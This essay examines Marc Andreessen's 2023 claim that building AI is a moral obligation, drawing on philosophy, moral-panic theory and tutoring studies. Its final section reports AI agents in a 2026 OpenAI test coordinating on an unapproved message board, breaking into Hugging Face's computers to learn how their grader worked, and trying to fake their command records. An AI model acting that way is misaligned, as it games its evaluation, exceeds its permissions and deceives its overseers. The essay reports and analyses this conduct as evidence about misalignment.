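# Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is "a moral obligation" to our children

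## What Andreessen wrote in June 2023

*Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is an essay of nearly 7,000 words by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published it on its website on 6 June 2023. Andreessen argued that artificial intelligence will improve almost everything people care about, and that the public fear of it is a moral panic, a sociologist's term for alarm out of proportion to the real threat. He also wrote that people have a moral obligation to develop AI and spread it, which means they would be doing wrong if they didn't. This is a stronger claim than saying that developing AI is good or permitted. In October 2023 he built on the essay in a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted, and called deaths from slowing AI a form of murder.

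Andreessen, born in 1971, made his name in software. At the University of Illinois, he and Eric Bina wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, which came out in 1993. He later co-founded the browser company Netscape, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in young technology companies. On the day the essay appeared, Guzman (2023) pointed out in Fortune, in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, that AI is central to many of these companies. Andreessen already had a following for his essays, chiefly "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) and "It's Time to Build" (2020). According to a legal notice under the AI essay, the views in it are his own and not the firm's.

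Andreessen's essay followed a spring of public warnings about AI. On 22 March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It added that it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a US Senate subcommittee to regulate the technology, according to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023).

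Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Leaders of Meta, on whose board Andreessen sits, had not signed. Andreessen published his essay a week later.

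### The benefits and the obligation

Andreessen opens by defining AI as mathematics and software that teach computers to understand and produce knowledge somewhat as people do. He calls it a program "like any other", which people own and control. His case for its benefits starts with social science research, which he reads as showing that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, from income and health to parenting. He also credits intelligence applied to science, medicine and energy with raising living standards roughly 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He reasons that AI can add to human intelligence, so everything intelligence has improved so far can get much better.

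Andreessen then predicts what AI will do, starting with children. Every child will have an AI tutor that stays with them as they grow up and offers "the machine version of infinite love". Every adult will have a similar assistant, and every scientist, artist, engineer and doctor will have an AI collaborator. He thinks the assistants of presidents, chief executives and other leaders may matter most, because a leader's better decisions affect everyone under them. He also expects faster growth in productivity and wages, new medicines, a golden age for the arts and fewer deaths in war, since commanders with AI advisers will make fewer blunders. He gives no dates for these predictions. The benefits he could point to in 2023 were more modest: image generators that let untrained people make pictures, chatbots that help some people through hard times, and a news report that medical chatbots answered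 patients with more empathy than doctors did.

Andreessen ends this list with the statement about obligation. He first calls AI quite possibly the best thing civilization has made, at least on a par with electricity and microchips. He then writes that the "development and proliferation of AI" is not a danger to be afraid of. He calls it "a moral obligation" and says that we owe it "to ourselves, to our children, and to our future". He adds that "We should be living in a much better world with AI" before starting the next section, "So Why The Panic?"

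He gives no moral principle for the obligation, such as a duty to help people in need or to leave one's descendants better off, so the reader has to work out why a very large benefit should oblige anyone to produce it. He also leaves unclear who has the obligation. In the passage on benefits, "we" means humankind, whose intelligence built the modern world, but by the end of the essay it means "we in the United States and the West".

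The word "proliferation" also extends the claim beyond the laboratories. A few companies and universities develop AI, while spreading it involves governments that could restrict it, firms that sell it and the public that takes it up. Andreessen states the obligation without limits, but by the end of the essay it has at least one, because he does not welcome the spread of every kind of AI. He wants open-source AI, whose code anyone may copy and alter, to "freely proliferate", yet he warns that China means to proliferate its own AI around the world.

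### The risks, China and the plan

The longest part of the essay deals with fears about AI. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have had bad effects and that a moral panic may start from a legitimate concern. He divides the people calling for regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", terms from the economics of regulation. He then discusses five risks in turn.

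Andreessen rejects four of the fears about AI. He considers the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is code and has no evolved drive to fight or survive. He answers the fear that AI will damage society through hate speech and misinformation by arguing that efforts to control what AI may say end in censorship. He argues that AI won't cause mass unemployment, because cheaper production leaves people with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. He also doesn't expect AI to cause crippling inequality, because the owners of a technology earn the most by selling it to everyone.

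Andreessen accepts one risk as real. He says there is "no question" that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will find it easier to do harm with the help of AI. He still opposes a ban because, he argues, AI consists of mathematics and code that are already everywhere, and stopping its spread would take a totalitarian state. He would instead rely on existing criminal law and use AI for defence. He says he knows of no proposed misuse that is not already a crime, and he suggests, for example, that people could counter fake videos with cryptographic signatures that prove a recording is real.

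After the five dangers, Andreessen adds one that he calls the greatest of all: China, rather than the United States and its allies, could come to dominate AI. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that model along with its 5G networks and loans. He borrows his answer from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." He therefore argues that the West should drive AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". The race with China gives him a reason for speed that his list of benefits lacks, since better medicine would still be welcome five years later, but finishing second in a race means losing it.

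The plan at the end has five parts:

- Big AI companies may build as fast and aggressively as they can, but may not achieve regulatory capture, the bending of rules to shut out competitors.
- Startups may do the same, with neither government help for themselves nor government protection for their larger rivals.
- Open-source AI faces no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments and companies together use AI to defend against its misuse, and also against malnutrition, disease and climate change.
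- The private sector, scientists and governments of the West work together to make Western AI dominant everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

The first three proposals are about what people should be free to do. A company that built AI slowly or not at all would do nothing wrong under them, which is odd if building AI is an obligation. Andreessen asks people to act only in the last two. As policy, the moral obligation is mostly a demand that governments not interfere with developers, with an exception for defence and for the contest with China. He closes by calling the engineers who build AI "heroes, every one", and says he and his firm are thrilled to back as many of them as they can.

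### His reasons and the first responses

Three weeks later, Andreessen discussed the essay in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, published in Ben Thompson's technology business newsletter, Stratechery. Thompson asked whom the essay was for and raised the cynical reading that an investor was talking up his own investments. Andreessen first said that the technology industry "has an obligation to explain what it's doing", because the field is complicated and changes almost daily. He also said that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and that demands for new laws had got to the point where he "couldn't just let that continue". He compared his frustration with what he had felt in 2020, when New York hospitals ran short of protective clothing and asked the public for rain ponchos. By this account, he wrote the essay to oppose regulation, which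 fits the plan at the end of it.

Thompson told his readers that he did "generally agree" with Andreessen about AI and that his attempts to push back might not satisfy all of them, but some of his questions were telling. Andreessen had said he held what the economist Thomas Sowell calls a constrained vision, the view that human beings know little and should proceed a step at a time. He accused those who predict catastrophe of having an unconstrained vision, a belief in sweeping transformation. Thompson asked whether Andreessen was himself unconstrained about how much good AI would do. Andreessen answered that the benefits, too, would arrive gradually and from many places. This forecast is more cautious than the one in his essay, where he writes of curing all diseases and travelling between the stars.

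Thompson also suspected that Andreessen included the passage on China because it would "resonate in Washington", and asked how a race with China fit with open-source AI. Andreessen replied that he assumes Chinese spies have penetrated all the American labs and get more or less nightly updates, so China will have the most advanced systems anyway. If he is right, the West cannot win by keeping the technology to itself, and the contest is over whose AI the rest of the world uses. Near the end of their exchange on risk, Thompson asked what would change his mind. Andreessen told Stratechery that he would change it if an AI woke up one day and started doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do".

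Other early readers disagreed about the tone as much as the argument. In Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die*, a South African guest essayist admitted to having fallen for gloomier accounts of AI and found Andreessen's view "refreshing and convincing". CNBC's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers', Warns the Bigger Danger is China Gaining AI Dominance*, called his perspective possibly "overly idealistic" and reminded readers that he "wants to make money on the AI revolution". The advertising blog Adpulp reproduced the lines on obligation in full and responded, "This is no longer PR or promotion. It's religion." Its writer heard a "papal tone" in them and wondered whether the promise of a tutor for every child meant every child in Palo Alto. The complaint is partly mockery, but it has some basis, since Andreessen asserts the obligation without arguing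 for it.

Much of the first coverage did not mention the obligation. Guzman led with Andreessen's demand that people stop "freaking out", and Gordon's *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) concentrated on his attack on content controls, noting that he gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far. Reporters who did mention the obligation often changed it. SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023), published the same day, left out "proliferation" and "ourselves", so the obligation was only to develop AI and was owed only to our children and the future.

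*Marc Andreessen predicts that children will have their own A.I.-powered tutors* (Prakash, 2023) changed the claim more, telling Fortune's readers that Andreessen considered "investing in the development of A.I." a moral obligation. *3 reasons why VC billionaire Marc Andreessen thinks 'A.I. is quite possibly…'* (Shin, 2023), also in Fortune, reported that the biggest risk he saw was not investing in AI quickly enough. Andreessen wrote neither. The greatest risk in his essay is a Chinese victory, and the legal notice beneath it warns readers not to take the content as investment advice. A duty to invest would be a duty to do what his firm does for a living, so readers who start from that paraphrase will find the claim more self-serving than its wording makes it. He does have a financial interest in AI, but that is separate from what he said people owe their children.

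The trade site NAB Amplify made a smaller change by adding the word "thus". In its summary, AI matches or surpasses electricity and microchips, "and thus, its development is a moral obligation". Andreessen stated the importance of AI and then the obligation to build it, and left readers to connect the two.

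## The argument that building AI is a moral obligation

Andreessen never set out his case for the obligation step by step, but the parts of his essay fit together like this:

1. Intelligence improves nearly every outcome in life.
2. AI can greatly add to human intelligence.
3. AI will therefore bring very large benefits.
4. The risks of AI do not outweigh those benefits.
5. People must bring about very large benefits when they can.

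If all five premises are true, people must develop AI. Andreessen argues for the first four and never states the fifth. Without it, the others show only that developing AI would be good.

Many acts, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, are admirable but not obligatory. An engineer who leaves an AI company to become a gardener may be giving up a chance to do a lot of good, but Andreessen needs premise (5) to show that she is doing wrong.

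### The race with China

Andreessen has a second argument that doesn't rely on (5). He says that China's government is also building AI, that it would use a lead to spread authoritarian control, and that the West can prevent this only by winning the race. This argument assumes that a society must protect itself from serious threats. Most people already accept that governments have this duty, so the moral premise is less disputed than that of his first argument.

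The argument from the race also narrows "we" from humankind to the West. An engineer in Shanghai who builds a good tutor for Chinese children is fulfilling a moral obligation under the argument from benefits, but is adding to what Andreessen calls the greatest risk of all under the argument from the race. If the reason to build AI is its benefits, everyone should have it, whoever made it, whereas the argument from the race implies that Western AI should spread everywhere and Chinese AI should not.

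Staying ahead in a race may also take less than full speed. If both sides agreed to slow down and could check on each other, neither would lose. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar in a TIME article of 29 March 2023, which Andreessen links to. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for the US military, to show China that America wasn't seeking an advantage. He wanted governments to track sales of AI chips and, as a last resort, to bomb data centres used to break the ban. He later wrote that he didn't expect anyone to adopt the plan.

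Andreessen answers that stopping AI would take a world government watching every computer. This is a stronger objection to a ban on all AI than to a limit on the largest data centres, which are few and hard to hide. He may be right that China and the United States would never trust each other enough to agree to such a limit. His argument for speed depends on that claim, but he doesn't defend it.

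### Three ways to read the missing premise

Premise (5) could mean several things, because duties differ in how much choice they leave. A perfect duty requires a particular act. For example, someone who has promised to repay a loan on Friday must repay it that day. An imperfect duty requires people to pursue a goal, such as helping others, but lets them choose how, when and how much.

Andreessen may be thinking of a duty of rescue, like the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond. The bioethicist John Harris (2005) made this kind of argument for medicine in *Scientific research is a moral duty*. He reasoned that if we can prevent serious harm without unreasonable sacrifice and don't, we share responsibility for it. Disease does serious harm, and relieving it often takes research. He concluded that people must support medical research with money and political backing, and sometimes by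 volunteering as subjects.

Harris added an argument from fairness. Nearly everyone has gained from vaccines and antibiotics, so a person who accepts such benefits and contributes nothing is a free rider. He compared taking part in research to jury service, and thought governments could in principle make participation in research compulsory, though he much preferred persuasion.

Harris's argument applies fairly well to AI that helps find medicines. It even gives a reason to hurry, since people die waiting for cures. But it covers only part of what Andreessen promises, because nobody needs to be rescued from living without interstellar travel or a golden age in the arts.

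The rescue argument also has conditions. Harris limited the duty to well-designed research with a reasonable prospect of important results, and to cases where the risk to "fully informed and consenting subjects" is small. If AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, the people at risk include billions who never agreed to that risk. Harris also denied that the duty is to help industry profit, and he held that it depends partly on fair access to the results. On this reading, people must share the cures that AI finds, such as a malaria drug, which patients can use without a copy of the model that found it.

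Chan and Harris (2008) pointed out in *Free Riders and Pious Sons* that one swimmer can rescue a drowning person on behalf of everyone on the beach. The duty is met if somebody makes the rescue and the others take a fair share of the burden, which for research can mean paying taxes that fund it. Applied to AI, this reasoning would leave most people with no duty to build anything, so long as enough capable developers were already at work. It would also favour public funding, which Andreessen wants to deny to startups, although he does want governments to use AI against disease and malnutrition.

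Several philosophers think that even Harris claimed too much. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris, accepts that research is an important good but objects that Harris showed it to be one good among many, which leaves people free to choose when, where and how they help. Iain Brassington, in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*, also rejected the appeal to fairness. He argued that patients already pay for research through taxes and insurance, and that feeding hungry people now may take priority over research that saves someone later.

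Chan and Harris replied that one duty does not cancel another. Someone who misses an appointment as a research subject to save a drowning child should go back the next day. They also compared supporting research to giving to charity, which is a real duty even though nobody can say exactly how much is enough. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that there is no duty to support research, but a weaker one to the claim that the duty is imperfect, because giving to charity is the standard example of an imperfect duty.

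If (5) describes an imperfect duty, an AI engineer and a nurse can both be fulfilling it. The duty doesn't require building AI at any particular pace, and it requires spreading AI only where that helps people. A company that builds AI slowly does nothing wrong if it does enough good in other ways. This reading is the easiest to defend, and it supports a conclusion Andreessen wants, that a government needs a reason to forbid building AI if doing so is one good way of helping others. But the government can cite the risks as its reason, and the dispute then returns to premise (4).

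The most demanding reading is that people must always choose the option with the best results. This could make developing AI a strict obligation, but premise (4) is then too weak to establish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building AI at full speed brings benefits worth 100 and harms worth 40, while a slower programme brings benefits worth 90 and harms worth 10. The benefits of full speed outweigh the harms, as (4) requires. But the slower programme has a net benefit of 80, compared with 60 for full speed, so people who must choose the option with the best results would have to choose the slower programme.

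Andreessen would therefore have to show that building AI "as fast and hard as we possibly can" is better than every alternative, including building it more carefully. Releasing a model for anyone to copy would be right only when it did more good than limiting access, but he wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. The principle would also oblige investors to give away any profits that could do more good elsewhere, and Andreessen doesn't ask anyone to do anything like that.

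*Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* gives another argument for a duty of this kind, based on an imaginary agreement to support research, which everyone has a reason to join because nobody knows what health care they will need. People who didn't know whether AI would cure them, put them out of work or kill them might well agree to develop it too, though they would presumably want to know the risks before agreeing on how fast to develop it.

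### What people owe their children

Andreessen says that we owe the development of AI "to our children" and "to our future", which may include people not yet born. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can have duties to people who don't exist. Chan and Harris reply that it would be wrong to put a poison in a reservoir if it took 200 years to become active, even though it would kill nobody alive today. They argue that the same reasoning applies to benefits, so we have as much reason to help future people as to help present ones. Their argument supports Andreessen, but it equally supports people who think AI will harm future generations.

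The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas based his ethics on responsibility to the future. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he treated the relation of parent and child as the model for all responsibility. A newborn can offer nothing in return, he argued, yet anyone who sees it knows that somebody must take care of it. Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility* that Jonas thought people have this duty because they have the power to act, and that modern technology has extended that power, and therefore the duty, to generations far in the future.

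Jonas drew a duty of caution from this. He held that people should act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, describes Jonas's method, a "heuristics of fear", in which people listen to the forecasts that warn of catastrophe when forecasts differ. Jonas also distrusted promises of utopia as a reason for taking risks, and Andreessen's essay makes many such promises.

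In his TIME article, Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner, whose daughter Nina had lost a tooth in the same week that GPT-4 did well on standardised tests. He described the grief of thinking that Nina is "not going to get a chance to grow up". He thought the most likely result of building an AI much smarter than people, under anything like present conditions, is that everyone dies, "including children who did not choose this". He saw the value of new medicines and considered exempting AI trained only on problems in biology from his proposed ban, but he would have given up the exemption if it complicated the ban.

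Andreessen and Yudkowsky agree that adults owe children a good future. If we believe AI will probably make children healthier and better educated, it follows that we should build it, but if we believe it will probably kill them, we should stop. Since both arguments rest on the same duty to children, choosing between them depends on what AI will do and on how much risk of a disaster is acceptable in exchange for a large benefit.

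Jonas's rule favours the worse forecast, but it doesn't reliably break the tie. As Guillaume notes, the rule doesn't depend on how probable the catastrophe is, and someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology. Andreessen also forecasts a catastrophe, a worldwide surveillance state. He could say that life under it is not "genuine human life", and that Jonas's rule therefore requires the West to win the race. Yudkowsky's best reply is that extinction is permanent, while a free society that falls behind can still recover. This is a good reason to give extinction extra weight, but how much still depends on how likely it is.

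### A tutor for every child

Andreessen's example of what AI offers children is a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". This example is a useful test of premises (1) to (3) because there is now some evidence about AI tutors.

The most favourable evidence comes from a physics course at Harvard. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a study of 194 students. For one lesson, half of them worked at home with an AI tutor while the other half attended a class built around group problem-solving, and for the next lesson they swapped. The tutor ran on GPT-4, and the teachers had given it detailed instructions and worked solutions. Students' median gain with the tutor was more than twice their gain in class, and they typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson with the tutor, against 60 in class. However, the study covered two lessons at a highly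 selective university, and students were tested soon after each one.

A larger experiment in Turkey had mixed results. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied almost 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version with teacher-written guidance that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only their books and notes. Compared with the third group, practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint-giving tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as it.

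These results support the idea that a well-designed tutor can help, and today's models are far better than GPT-4. They also show that premise (2) is ambiguous, because AI can improve what people do while using it without improving what they can do on their own, as happened with the Turkish students. Andreessen could reply that his tutor never leaves the child's side, so there will be no exam without it. That is reasonable for long division, which most adults do with a calculator. It is harder to accept for judgement, since people need some of their own to notice when the AI is wrong.

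Premise (1) has a related gap. The research Andreessen relies on compares people with one another and finds that smarter people tend to do better. Some outcomes on his list, such as occupational status, are relative, so not everyone can move up if everyone gets smarter. Giving a person a smart assistant is also different from making the person smarter, so the assistant may not bring the longer life or better parenting that Andreessen associates with intelligence.

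Neither experiment tested love. The closest product on the market was the AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend, and Andreessen's firm had a large stake in one. On 23 March 2023, eleven weeks before the essay appeared, Character.AI announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers, Gunderson Dettmer, confirmed in *a16z Led $150M Series A of Character.AI* (2023) that the firm led the round. Wang (2023), a partner at the firm, wrote in *Investing in Character.AI* that her chats on the service had grown into "a meaningful relationship" and that her husband joked about her "AI Life Coach".

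Families later sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had also struggled to make money.

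The case is relevant to the "proliferation" of AI, though a bankruptcy doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the deaths, and companion chatbots serve a different purpose from tutors. The children in the Turkish experiment used a product that researchers were studying, while Character.AI's young users had a new kind of relationship with a machine before anyone knew much about its effects. Harris, who argued for a duty to take part in research, held that researchers should turn to people who can't consent for themselves only when no one else is suitable. By that standard, an obligation to develop AI for children would include testing it carefully before spreading it.

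Andreessen's firm still sees a role for human teachers. In September 2026, Torenberg (2026) announced in *Incubating The Horowitz Andreessen Academy* a full-time, in-person school in San Francisco for young people leaving high school, with human instructors, coaches and mentors. Students will use AI on problems too hard to solve without it. Torenberg argued that online networks are "thin" and that talented young people need a physical place to meet. The school's students will be older than the children in Andreessen's example, and they could also have AI tutors. Still, the plan suggests that an education provides more than patience and knowledge, even in infinite amounts.

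The American literary scholar Alan Jacobs raised two broader objections in margin notes on Andreessen's essay. He complained that Andreessen counts only the good uses of intelligence. People have also used science and mathematics to build weapons, and AI would add to that ability. Andreessen hopes that AI advisers will make war less deadly. Jacobs answered that some leaders want to kill many people, and that good advice would help them do it.

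Andreessen's best reply is that premise (3) is about the overall balance of benefits and harms. Intelligence has produced both nuclear weapons and antibiotics, and most people live far better than their ancestors did. Jacobs himself called the rise in living standards "absolutely true". The reply works for the past, but it can't settle whether the balance will stay positive, because past benefits are little evidence about a technology that might be able to end them.

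Jacobs also accused Andreessen of a "bait and switch". Early in the essay AI is infinitely compassionate, but when Andreessen turns to the fear that it might kill people, it is only code and wants nothing. This seems to make code capable of love but not of malice. Andreessen could answer that he was describing behaviour. An AI tutor can respond patiently to the hundredth wrong answer without feeling anything, and "the machine version" of love may mean no more than that. This answer removes the contradiction but weakens his case on risk. If a program can act lovingly without feeling love, it can also act destructively without feeling hatred, so the fact that it isn't alive doesn't show that it is safe.

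## Whether fear of AI is a moral panic

Andreessen took the phrase "moral panic" from sociology. Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to fights between two groups of teenagers, the mods and the rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s. Cohen thought the fights were no worse than the brawls young people had been having for years after football matches. Newspapers exaggerated the fights, the authorities cracked down, and the teenagers became "folk devils", a group that respectable people blame for a wider decline.

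In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for a moral panic:

- Concern: many people worry about what some group is doing.
- Hostility: they treat the group as an enemy.
- Consensus: at least a large part of society agrees that the threat is serious.
- Disproportion: the alarm is greater than the actual harm warrants.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up and dies down quickly.

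Andreessen defines a moral panic more loosely, as "a social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world, society or both. His definition leaves out hostility and replaces disproportion with a claim about how the fear spreads. But true beliefs also spread from person to person. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer, for example, heard it from somebody else.

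Fear of AI fits some of the five criteria better than others. Concern was certainly high in 2023. Consensus was weaker, since computer scientists disagreed in public about the danger. Hostility is hard to apply, because the most obvious folk devils are the heads of AI companies, and several of them signed the statement warning of extinction.

Volatility is the feature of a moral panic that fits fear of AI worst. More than three years after Andreessen's essay, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described soaring public outrage over data centres and the threat to jobs. A few days later, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. People can oppose a data centre without fearing extinction, so these votes are weak evidence about the fear Andreessen most wanted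 to dispel. Still, public alarm about AI in general has not died down.

Disproportion matters most, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda said the whole concept rests on it. Judging it requires an estimate of the danger. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, roughly as many as in the Second World War, and it would be hard to call the alarm of 2023 excessive. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number would be 8,000, and the same alarm would look absurd. Andreessen therefore has to show that the risk is small before he can call the fear a moral panic.

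Andreessen concedes that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern. The fear of AIDS in the 1980s is an example. British sociologists held a meeting titled "AIDS: The Latest Moral Panic". They had some justification, because newspapers were writing about a "gay plague" and stirring up hatred of gay men, but the disease has since killed more than 40 million people.

### False alarms and correct warnings

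Andreessen also writes that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and he lists electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about new inventions. The guest essayist in Daily Maverick mentioned its warnings about typewriters and air travel and found them all "amusing in hindsight".

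Some past alarms were certainly unfounded. In 1954 the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed that comic books were turning children into delinquents. Comics came up in congressional hearings, some groups burned them, and publishers adopted a code that restricted what they could print. The last publisher to follow the code dropped it in 2011, and hardly anyone now believes that horror comics produced a generation of criminals.

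In his notes on Andreessen's essay, Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive. The people who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol are well-known candidates, and in both cases the public and governments were not alarmed enough. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain didn't ban asbestos completely until 1999. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that putting lead in petrol would poison the public, but companies sold leaded petrol for cars until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop.

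Even the archive's own examples are less clear-cut than they seem. It presents cars as a false alarm, but the people who said cars would kill were right. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, though most of us think cars are worth having anyway.

If every important technology causes alarm, as Andreessen says, then alarm about AI is not evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe. The share of past warnings that came true would be a better guide, but nobody can calculate it from a collection of only the warnings that didn't.

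One difference between lead and AI helps Andreessen's case. Henderson and Hamilton were warning about a known poison that had already killed workers making the additive. In 2023 nobody could point to a victim of an AI that had escaped human control. It is therefore reasonable to ask how an AI could escape control and harm people at all, and Andreessen says it couldn't.

### "It doesn't have goals"

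Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", which means giving something a property that things of its kind can't have, such as giving Tuesday a colour. He says AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

Christoph Janz, an investor at the venture capital firm Point Nine, replied a week later in the firm's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. He said he agreed completely with Andreessen about the benefits and that his firm was excited to invest in them. But he suggested that the sentence about goals packed an exceptional number of questionable assumptions into very few words. He also objected that this sentence was Andreessen's only argument about the danger, and that the rest attacked the people who worry about it.

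Janz explained the danger with a standard thought experiment in which someone tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. The AI needs only to choose actions that lead to more paperclips, much as a chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate. Andreessen may be right that AI has no goals if "goal" means a feeling of wanting something. But the people he is answering use the word to mean a result that a system steers towards, and software can have goals of that kind.

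The American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also agreed with much of Andreessen's essay, but not with its dismissal of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. He pointed out that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down. The reactor had no desires, and Soviet engineers built it and a Soviet ministry owned it, but its operators still couldn't control it on the night of the accident. Patel's example is a counterexample to Andreessen's assumption that the people who build and own a technology also control it.

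A defender of Andreessen could answer that physicists understood how a reactor might fail, while an AI able to overpower its makers was still imaginary. That is a fair point about the evidence in 2023, but it is a different argument from the claim that it is a category error to say AI could have goals. If it were a category error, no discovery could make it true. Yet Andreessen told Stratechery that devious behaviour by an AI would change his mind, so he treated the question as one that evidence could settle.

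Andreessen also objects that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were "getting into a danger zone". These are good questions, because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction and a prediction with no date can always come true later. Some people who warned of extinction said little more than that nobody could rule it out.

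Researchers can test some of the theory's predictions, however. If misalignment is a real problem, AI systems trained to hit a target should sometimes do so in ways their makers didn't want, and more capable systems should be better at getting around controls. If researchers looked hard and kept finding that AI systems did what their makers intended, that would count against the theory. Andreessen's own forecasts should be tested too. His claim that technology doesn't destroy jobs "and never will" is also a prediction without a date.

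### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. During the tests, agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Three investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They published their findings in August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

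In a summary with the same title, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), described how the trouble began. An agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task honestly and set up a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. About 1,200 agents, each running in its own environment, used the board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason, according to the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, was to learn how the automatic scorer graded them so they could trick it. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts in order to get information for the rest, and others experimented with faking the record of the commands they had run.

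Andreessen wrote that AI "doesn't have goals" and that people control it. These agents pursued an aim for days, dropped methods that failed and divided the work among themselves, and OpenAI had not approved any of it. That is misalignment in the ordinary sense of the term, and it doesn't require a program to come alive. Whether the agents meet the standard Andreessen gave Stratechery depends partly on wording. He could say that nothing woke up, because OpenAI had set the agents a test and they pursued a passing grade, but the machine in the paperclip story doesn't wake up either.

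The incident is weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone. Greenblatt reported that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even while they were trying to fool the scorer. The exercise was also a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked for. The investigators looked mostly at a single week, using about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, under an agreement that excluded the company's safeguards. They took no payment from OpenAI and said the report marked any redactions important to their conclusions.

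Other evidence from 2026 is more reassuring. AI companies now publish reports on how dangerous they think their models are, which partly answers Andreessen's question about the danger zone. Anthropic published a 186-page report in August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also became less sure of its rating for AI that automates research, because its models had become too capable for the best tests to measure.

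In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. Andreessen can therefore fairly say that anyone who thinks today's models are about to kill everybody is more frightened than the evidence warrants.

But METR reached that conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Andreessen argues that AI is the wrong kind of thing to be dangerous in this way, an argument that would apply equally to a model a thousand times more capable. METR's reason for calm applies only until the models improve, and they are improving fast. The review also covers only Anthropic, and it was another company's agents that attacked Hugging Face.

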